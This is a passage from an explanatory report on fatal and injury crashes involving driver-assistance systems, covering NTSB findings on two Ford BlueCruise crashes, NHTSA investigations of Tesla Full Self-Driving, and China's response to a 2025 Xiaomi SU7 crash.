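| Clear view of the stopped vehicle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, less any time another car blocked it |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze, last 5 seconds | Mostly on the centre screen | On the windshield throughout |
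| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The San Antonio driver, a 44-year-old man, was on his way home to Houston and following directions on the car's centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stationary in the middle lane of Interstate 10. Nobody established why it had stopped, but its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. Police video and the Honda's bulb filaments suggest that at least some of its rear lights were on. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." A woman driving ahead of him had seen the Honda in time and changed lanes.

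In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. Moments later the Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver was standing in the road and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car, and both died. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the 23-year-old Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. A later test also found cannabis. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and doing no more than 64 mph.

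### Why the cars did not brake

Two systems in the Mach-E can brake for a vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control is part of BlueCruise. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes hard when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, puts it at 62 mph in a statement quoted in *Ford Mustang Mach-E BlueCruise Investigation Upgraded*. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph.

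The rule exists because radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching but poor at identifying it. When a car is travelling at 70 mph, a stopped vehicle, a road sign and a bridge support all approach it at 70 mph. If the car braked for all of them, it would brake for bridges, and the traffic behind might hit it. The software therefore discounts radar signals from stationary objects. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the rule does not apply to a car that slows to a stop in front of the Ford. A driver who has often felt the car brake behind slowing traffic could easily assume that it would also brake for a vehicle that had stopped earlier.

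A faster car needs more distance to stop, so it has to identify an obstacle from further away, and Ford told investigators that its sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object at long range. The NTSB assumed that a car takes 0.2 seconds to build up full braking and then slows at 1 g. Its stopping distance is then roughly 0.2v + v²/2g, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which gives 146 feet at 62 mph and about 195 feet at 72 mph.

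According to its log, the Philadelphia car was about 209 feet from the Elantra two seconds before impact, so it had to brake almost immediately to stop in time. At that moment the system was tracking a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis. It then registered no vehicle for about a second, and registered a stationary one, 49 feet away, only 0.4 seconds before impact. Its confidence in that detection was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The forward camera never registered a threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded.

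The equivalent module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing. Other data show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it, but they don't show what the radar and camera detected.

Emergency braking requires such high confidence to avoid false alarms, which were also why Uber delayed braking. The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' tests, but those with a stopped car tested emergency braking at no more than 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at high speed in the dark. Its owner's manual stated that emergency braking worked up to the car's top speed and warned that it performed worse at night. The manual did not mention the limitation that mattered most here, which was that the cruise control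 did not respond to stopped vehicles on fast roads.

From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to about 90 mph, including at night. Even late braking can make a crash much less severe. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph would hit an obstacle at about 39 mph if it began to brake 146 feet away. In one study of crash data, that difference in impact speed cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

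### How the camera misread the drivers

A camera on top of the steering column monitors the driver. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, BlueCruise shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver does not look up, the alerts become more urgent and the car finally brakes. But looking at the windshield for only 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

In San Antonio, this reset made the monitoring nearly useless. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. That adds up to one second watching the road, although the factual part of the NTSB report gives 0.4. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

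The two earlier alerts were early-stage warnings and the log shows no escalation, so the driver presumably looked up each time, which was enough to silence them. Like the Tesla reminders, they encouraged drivers to do only the minimum needed to make them stop.

Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, uses a stricter rule for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. According to the NTSB, the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert came before those 30 seconds began. The recorded glances within the period still add up to 10 to 13 seconds, enough to reach the European limit if he never looked at the road for two seconds in between. Another chime might have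 come in time, but it is hard to say whether he would have responded to it any better than to the first two.

The Philadelphia camera failed differently, recording the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and rating her attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the picture. The object looks like a phone resting on the steering wheel.

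In November 2024, investigators tested whether the camera could miss a phone held above the steering wheel. They seated a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E and matched his position to hers. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the windshield. The camera, which is on the steering column, measures the direction of the driver's eyes but cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

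The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Her phone records contain no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never obtained the phone to check for other activity. The NTSB says she was likely using a phone. Even if she was looking at the road, the "attentive" rating was misleading, because a drunk driver can look straight at a hazard and fail to react, and Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment.

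### Alcohol, distraction and design

On 31 March 2026 the NTSB determined that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it attributed partly to distraction "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. In the Philadelphia crash, it also cited the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis. It listed the Ford's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. The contributing factors in Philadelphia were the driver's speed and Ford's allowing BlueCruise to run without effective speed control.

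Overreliance is an inference here because, as at Tempe, nobody measured how much the drivers trusted the cars. The inference is stronger for the San Antonio driver, who had owned the car since it was new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand the system. The NTSB says unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash, but acknowledges that it could not determine how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

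The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against the design. Nearly two minutes before impact, when the driver had not yet engaged BlueCruise, the car was already going 77 mph and the log recorded her eyes as off the road. She switched to hands-free mode only 86 seconds before the crash. A drunk driver going that fast might well have hit the Elantra even without automation. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case still had no trial date.

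Ford's design nevertheless let the car hold 71 to 72 mph in a 45 mph zone without anyone touching a pedal. The Mach-E has a form of cruise control that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require it. Even when it is on, drivers can set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph here. At 45 mph, an attentive driver would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds, and the car's speed would have been within the range at which testers had tried its collision warning.

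Of the two crashes, the one in San Antonio is the better evidence that BlueCruise's design was at fault, even though the driver had ample opportunity to prevent it. The road was straight and lit, and the woman ahead of him had avoided the Honda. Police saw no sign that he was intoxicated, although the record includes no blood test. People also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, but a driver who steers by hand and looks away for more than five seconds at 75 mph will probably drift out of the lane. BlueCruise removed that consequence, then classed the driver as attentive while he spent four of the last five seconds looking at a screen.

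Ford had reason to expect some of these problems. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that the company ran an early trial with Super Cruise, the General Motors equivalent, in which 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged. A quarter assumed that the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford changed its displays and alerts before releasing BlueCruise. According to the Hindustan Times' *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford told the Wall Street Journal that it had found no sign of confusion since the launch. Clearer displays help drivers who misunderstand the system, but the San Antonio driver apparently understood it and still looked away.

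Ford also told the Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and cited more than half a billion miles of use. Like Tesla's mileage figures, the total lacks a matched comparison, and Ford's condition excludes inattentive driving, which is the problem at issue. At the hearing, however, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said such systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people rely on them too much (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*).

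### Recommendations, Ford's reply and the defect investigation

The NTSB asked Ford to make the camera system count repeated short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to limit speeding more tightly and to keep emergency braking, which drivers can currently switch off, on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring on all new Level 2 cars, and that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for designing such systems.

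Two further NTSB recommendations to NHTSA would have new cars automatically notify their makers of serious Level 2 crashes and record what the automation was doing. Carmakers have to report these crashes to NHTSA, but only those they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars sent, whereas the data Ford's cars sent was not designed to identify crashes, so these totals can't be used to compare the systems' safety.

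Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and noted that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. The NTSB did rule out mechanical defects in both cars, but it also listed "implementation deficiencies", meaning faults in how Ford had designed the system to work. Ford did not address those in its statement. The module that should have recorded BlueCruise data in the San Antonio car also failed, though this did not contribute to the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived.

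The NTSB cannot compel Ford or NHTSA to act. It asked for data recording in 2017, but NHTSA dropped a planned step towards requiring it in 2025. The NTSB therefore classified its new data-recording recommendation as "unacceptable response" on the day it issued it. NHTSA has made more progress on driver monitoring, which it is researching, but it has no standard yet.

NHTSA opened an investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, after which it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. According to EVMagz, the analysis covers 129,222 Mach-Es. By the time of the upgrade, in January 2025, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Mach-Es and similar Fords. Few of these crashes and reports closely resemble the fatal crashes. In its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford that June, NHTSA counted four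 frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones. According to Jacobs, Ford replied that nine crashes had occurred in hands-free mode and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse.

NHTSA's investigation was still open in early 2026, and public reports show no recall from it. The agency is examining the system's limitations and whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds them. If it concludes that drivers predictably cannot, Ford's argument that they should have been paying attention will be weaker.

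## Tesla Full Self-Driving: missing warnings and disputed responsibility

In the two BlueCruise crashes, the cars gave their drivers no useful warning of the vehicle ahead. NHTSA is examining a related problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. When glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view, FSD may keep driving without warning the driver.

FSD is a Level 2 system, but it does much more than BlueCruise. It changes lanes, stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions and drives on city streets as well as highways. NHTSA has opened a second investigation into FSD's traffic violations.

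### Driving with cameras alone

In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. FSD now uses eight cameras to view the road, according to *Article 39*, the safety case Tesla wrote for European regulators. A neural network trained to imitate good human driving turns the images into a trajectory.

Cameras can read signs, traffic lights and lane markings, which radar cannot, but they need contrast. Low sun can wash out part of the picture, and in fog or dust a distant car fades into the background. These conditions affect radar much less, so a car with both sensors can still use radar when the cameras fail. With two sensors, however, the software must decide which to rely on when they disagree, and radar has its own trouble with stationary vehicles, as the Ford crashes showed. A car with only cameras avoids these conflicts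 but has no other sensor to reveal errors in the picture.

The software therefore has to work out from the images themselves whether they are good enough. This is difficult because a car hidden in fog can look much like an empty road in fog. NHTSA calls Tesla's software for this a degradation detection system. NHTSA's questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, give some idea of how it works. The agency asked how many training images showed fog, glare or airborne dust, what confidence value triggers an alert, and how often the software had been right and wrong.

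These questions are about a classifier, which scores each view and reacts when the score crosses a threshold. Setting that threshold means trading false alarms against missed hazards, as Uber and Ford had to do with automatic braking. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause.

### Nine crashes and late alerts

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 in response to reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

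In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of some of these crashes only from Tesla's answers to the agency. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so nothing prompted the car to slow down, and its behaviour did not warn the driver.

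The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to the NHTSA document closing the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the problem of glare. Better processing of the camera's signal may well recover detail from a glaring image, but it can do less about dust or thick fog, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the camera.

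Nine crashes in a fleet this large do not give a failure rate, because NHTSA started from crashes and did not count the occasions when an alert came in time. The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

A missing alert can matter even though drivers have to watch the road and can see the fog, because they cannot see how much the fog affects the cameras. If the car has warned them before, they may take the lack of a warning to mean that FSD can handle the conditions. NHTSA wrote in July that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

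A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so a driver who is not looking at the display could miss it even if it appears in time. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to respond.

The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has. Several concern visibility. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over when visibility worsened, regardless of what the owner's manual said.

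NHTSA also asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone proves little. Tesla was due to answer the letter by 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the document, photon counting and driver alerts. The public record shows no recall from the investigation so far.

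### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened the second investigation on 7 October 2025 to examine manoeuvres that break traffic law. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million cars. Most of the incidents are complaints whose details the agency had not yet verified.

Many of the reported incidents involved red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD on ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault rather than random errors. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. In other reports, cars entered opposing lanes during a turn, crossed double yellow lines, or went straight from a turn-only lane.

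At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop, so their drivers could reasonably assume that the car had detected the light. If the car then moves off, the driver has to notice and brake before it reaches the crossing traffic. Some complainants said that FSD gave no warning, and NHTSA is examining whether such sudden manoeuvres can prevent even a driver who is supervising properly from intervening in time. This problem differs from poor visibility, which affects what the car can detect, because the driver may have no information about what the car will do next.

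Version 15 of Tesla's FSD, the latest release, began reaching customers in November 2026. It replaces the old diagram on the centre screen with Reality View, a realistic video that the car generates of its surroundings. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), arrows show the turns that FSD plans to make, and the network that drives the car also produces the picture. An early arrow could help a driver catch a wrong turn. But if the network fails to detect another car in fog, the planned path may not account for that car and the picture may not show it. A realistic picture is also easier to mistake for a camera feed than a diagram is, and drivers have to look away from the road to see it.

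The investigation has moved slowly. Electrek (2026) reported that NHTSA wants a timeline of each incident starting 30 seconds before the violation, including the software version and any warnings to the driver. Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. The agency extended the deadline for some of them to 9 March, then to 13 April. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a further partial extension on 20 March. No public filing since then shows that NHTSA has upgraded or closed the case.

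### How strictly Tesla monitors drivers

Tesla monitors the driver with a cabin camera and a torque sensor. If the driver does not respond to escalating warnings, the car slows to a stop. The camera should prevent drivers from silencing a reminder by nudging the wheel, as drivers did in the month-long Autopilot study.

But Tesla can change how strict the monitoring is with each update. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the version 15 release notes, which list two changes as improvements to monitoring. The camera now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, and the system is less strict in "higher speed driver profiles", the settings in which FSD drives faster. The first change should catch more inattention, but the second is hard to defend on safety grounds because a faster car travels farther during each glance away.

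In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the transportation secretary what regulators would do about drivers who sleep with FSD on. He was responding to an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that owners have fooled the driver-monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system improved.

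Videos that people choose to post cannot show how common this is, and some may be staged, but any genuine ones show that the monitoring can fail. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a prompt that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". The prompt invites drivers to use a system that needs their supervision when they are too drowsy to supervise it well.

A possible example came the following month, on 13 October, when a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a highway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If it was, both the driver monitoring and the detection of the closure failed.

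Tesla argues from its own data that drivers stay attentive. It reports that the driver monitor had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America. But this figure includes only the inattention that the monitor detected. If a driver fell asleep and sunglasses fooled the camera, the car's lane changes would count among the 97.5% without a warning, so the figure cannot show that the monitor works.

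### The European approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. According to Popa, it did so under UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch approval without doing their own tests.

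Some of what Tesla does in the United States conflicts with the regulation, so the company asked for exemptions under Article 39, a provision of EU law for new technologies. It wanted the car to be allowed to start manoeuvres by itself and to skip requests to hold the wheel if the camera could monitor the driver. It also wanted the car to be allowed to corner harder than the rules permit, and to exceed the detected speed limit at times to match the surrounding traffic.

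Tesla's remaining request was that the car be allowed to start a manoeuvre even when the driver shows signs of inattention or a warning is active. To support this, Tesla reported that more than 90% of drivers in its European tests had checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed a lane line. Those tests used engineering vehicles, whose drivers probably watch more closely than owners do in everyday driving. The exemption has some merit, since a car that stays in a closing lane because its driver has looked away could create a new danger. But it would also let the car begin a lane change despite evidence that nobody is supervising.

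The Dutch assessment has been confidential at Tesla's request since 2024, so outsiders cannot check how RDW weighed such points. Approval across the whole EU was still pending in late 2026, and the Swedish report *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from Dagens PS, mentions speculation about a vote in December. Tesla had already changed the product's name and promised that its cars would exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. Tests in Belgium and Denmark had found problems with speed limits and signs, and one car in Copenhagen drove onto a cycle path.

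### Who is responsible

Tesla holds that the driver is always responsible for driving. In its European submission, it points out that SAE levels describe how the maker intends to divide the work between driver and car, not how capable the technology is. FSD could therefore handle almost every situation and still be Level 2. This reading of the SAE standard is correct, but it does not settle whether a maker shares the blame when people predictably fail to do their part. Courts and safety agencies approach that question differently. A civil jury decides who must pay, the NTSB looks for a probable cause, and NHTSA decides whether the car has a safety defect.

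A Florida jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash between the driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had overstated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

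In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict concerned Autopilot on a 2019 car, so it does not bind a court in a case about FSD, but it shows that a driver's admitted carelessness does not necessarily clear the manufacturer.

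The crash in Katy, Texas, at first seemed a stronger case against the software. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 drove straight through the junction at the end of a residential street and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The Associated Press report *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) states that the driver told police the self-driving software had been on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that he said he had passed out.

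The car's data showed that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was doing more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver's statement that the system was on was true, but it left out the override and so did not explain the speed. Four days after the crash, Tesla had given much the same account as the report, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

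The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although The Next Web wrote that the agency had found the driver, not FSD, to be the cause. The data record the position of the pedal, but not why he pressed it. He could have done so deliberately, by mistake or while losing consciousness. An electronic fault seems less likely. According to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, on 4 December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition that blamed such a fault for sudden acceleration in about 2.2 million older Teslas, and concluded that driver error was the probable explanation. It also remains unresolved whether a car should accelerate when the driver fully presses the pedal but the road ahead ends at a house.

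In both Key Largo and Katy, the driver's foot overrode the automation, which makes it hard to blame the software for the car's speed. The Miami jury in the Key Largo case still held Tesla partly liable for how it had designed and promoted the system. Both cases also depended on data from the car, which are less convincing as evidence in a manufacturer's favor when the manufacturer controls who sees them. In the Katy case, the data quickly corrected a misleading first account. In the Key Largo case, the automated-vehicle safety specialist Koopman (2025) writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Tesla said it did not have a crash report that the car had in fact sent to it.

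### What miles per crash can show

Tesla's main defence of FSD is its overall safety record. Its October 2026 report gives these figures for the preceding 12 months:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,164 |

Teslas go about three times as far between major collisions with FSD on as with it off. This comparison is more useful than the ninefold difference between the first and last rows, which Tesla advertises. Much of that difference has nothing to do with FSD, since manually driven Teslas already go three times as far as the average car. The average car is more than 12 years old, and many cars that age lack automatic emergency braking.

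The main problem with the figures is that the miles being compared may differ in kind, which collecting more miles would not correct. Chance is a smaller problem. An earlier edition of the figures rested on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, random variation would move the rate by only about 7% either way.

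Road type, for example, affects the comparison, although it explains only a small part of the ninefold gap. In the 2025 edition that Koopman examined, Tesla's figures for the average driver were one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, a driver who did 35% of their mileage on highways would have a major collision about every 660,000 miles. If they did 65% on highways, roughly FSD's share in 2025, they would have one about every 890,000 miles without driving any more safely.

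Tesla's European submission compares collision rates on similar roads. It reports 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. These are the most informative figures Tesla has published, but the company acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of each situation, and that the results are not causal estimates. If drivers switch FSD off in fog, or FSD hands over in glare, the dangerous miles count as manual driving. The comparison is therefore least reliable in conditions such as those in NHTSA's visibility investigation.

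Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, whereas federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes an error and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla does not attribute the crash to FSD. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) also objected that Tesla compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with a national figure that includes less severe crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Crashes that destroy the car's communications may also never reach Tesla's database.

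Koopman concludes that the figures tell us nothing useful, and that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous. This seems slightly too sceptical about the comparison by road type, which at least makes a large harmful effect less likely. He is right that most of the known problems with the figures make FSD look safer, and nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of the threefold advantage would remain if they were corrected. Carmakers do not have to give NHTSA the mileage behind such claims, and Tesla redacts crash report details that other companies disclose.

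Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision attributable to FSD. This is weak evidence about major collisions, because an ordinary driver would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without one, based on Tesla's estimate of the US average. The absence of minor collisions is better evidence because they are more common, but Tesla decided which collisions to attribute to FSD.

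The company's claims for version 15 are harder still to check. A Tesla engineer wrote that it was 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet. If the claim refers to major collisions, version 15 would have about one every 150 million miles, so confirming it would take a very long time on the road. The release notes refer instead to a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate", which Tesla has not defined.

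A system with a low average crash rate can also have a specific defect. FSD could prevent many rear-end collisions in clear weather and still fail to warn drivers about glare, and NHTSA can order a recall over the missing warning regardless of the average crash rate.

Tesla now plans to let customers' cars drive without a person supervising them. On an earnings call in October 2026, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the first of these cars could join its robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. FSD's mileage figures cannot be used to predict how those cars will perform, because they leave out every crash that a driver prevented by taking over. With attentive drivers, a system that needs a driver to take over every 10,000 miles could have the same crash record as one that never does.

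## The Xiaomi crash of 2025 and rules on what driver assistance may be called

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, and caught fire. All three people in the car died. The SU7, launched a year earlier, was the smartphone maker's first car. The driver had been using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 system that controls speed, changes lanes and takes ramps on highways. Eighteen days after the crash, Chinese officials told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". NHTSA, by contrast, has so far only asked Tesla whether its statements imply too much.

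### Two to four seconds

Xiaomi released a summary of the car's log on 1 April. These entries come from Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Request to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left by 22 degrees, brake pedal at 31% |
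| 22:44:26 | Driver steers right by 1 degree, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact at an estimated 97 km/h |

Roadworks had closed part of the expressway, and barriers guided traffic into the opposite carriageway. The driver had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact. The log records times only in whole seconds, so either figure could be off by almost a second. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover, which fits the upper end of the range.

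This driver took over within about a second, which is fast. The Uber operator in Tempe needed three seconds to take the wheel after an alert earlier on her trip, and drivers in the month-long Tesla study took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after a routine reminder. Some drivers in an AAA Foundation experiment took five seconds or more when their system unexpectedly switched off. After taking the wheel, the driver in Anhui still had to see that the road crossed to the other side and steer there.

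At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres a second. Allowing for the speed it lost, the SU7 was roughly 60 to 120 metres from the barrier when the warning came. A car needs about 59 metres to stop from 116 km/h under the braking assumptions the NTSB used for the Ford crashes, so full automatic braking at the moment of the warning might just have been enough. A driver who braked fully after one second would have needed about 91 metres, and one who did so after three seconds would have needed about 156. The SU7 lost only 19 km/h, an average deceleration of 0.13 to 0.27 g, less than a third of full braking. Xiaomi's summary does not explain why neither the car nor the driver braked harder.

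All of these figures come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how the crash looked. The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of the victims, said he was sceptical of the company's account. Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that Xiaomi gave its logs to the authorities on 31 March and that Tongling set up a special team to investigate.

The log cannot show what the driver believed about NOA. The two early alerts suggest some inattention, but the second came more than seven minutes before the crash, and the driver reacted quickly at the end. The late warning is a better-documented problem than the name NOA. The crash led to China's restrictions on advertising, but it is rather weak evidence for them, so the case for the restrictions has to rest on other studies.

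### What Chinese regulators did

China tightened its rules a month before the crash. On 25 February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice on cars with Level 2 systems and remote software updates. The law firm CMS, in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, explains that makers must test these systems sufficiently and specify their limits. If a car crashes while a system is in use, the maker must report it within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is injured or killed. Makers must also regularly report how far their cars have driven with the system on, and how often it switched off because of a fault or because it had reached its limits. US carmakers do not have to give regulators that mileage.

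The ministry then met nearly 60 carmakers' representatives on 16 April. According to a transcript of the meeting that Reuters reported on and an attendee confirmed, officials banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The ministry's own short statement was more general. It told carmakers to inform consumers accurately and not to exaggerate, as Xiao (2025) reports in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*. It also presented the meeting as a clarification of the February notice, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). The ban on particular words therefore seems to have begun as an instruction at the meeting, and its legal force is hard to judge from outside. China already had rules against false advertising. Two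 days before the meeting, police had warned of fines that could reach five to ten times the cost of a misleading advertisement, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*.

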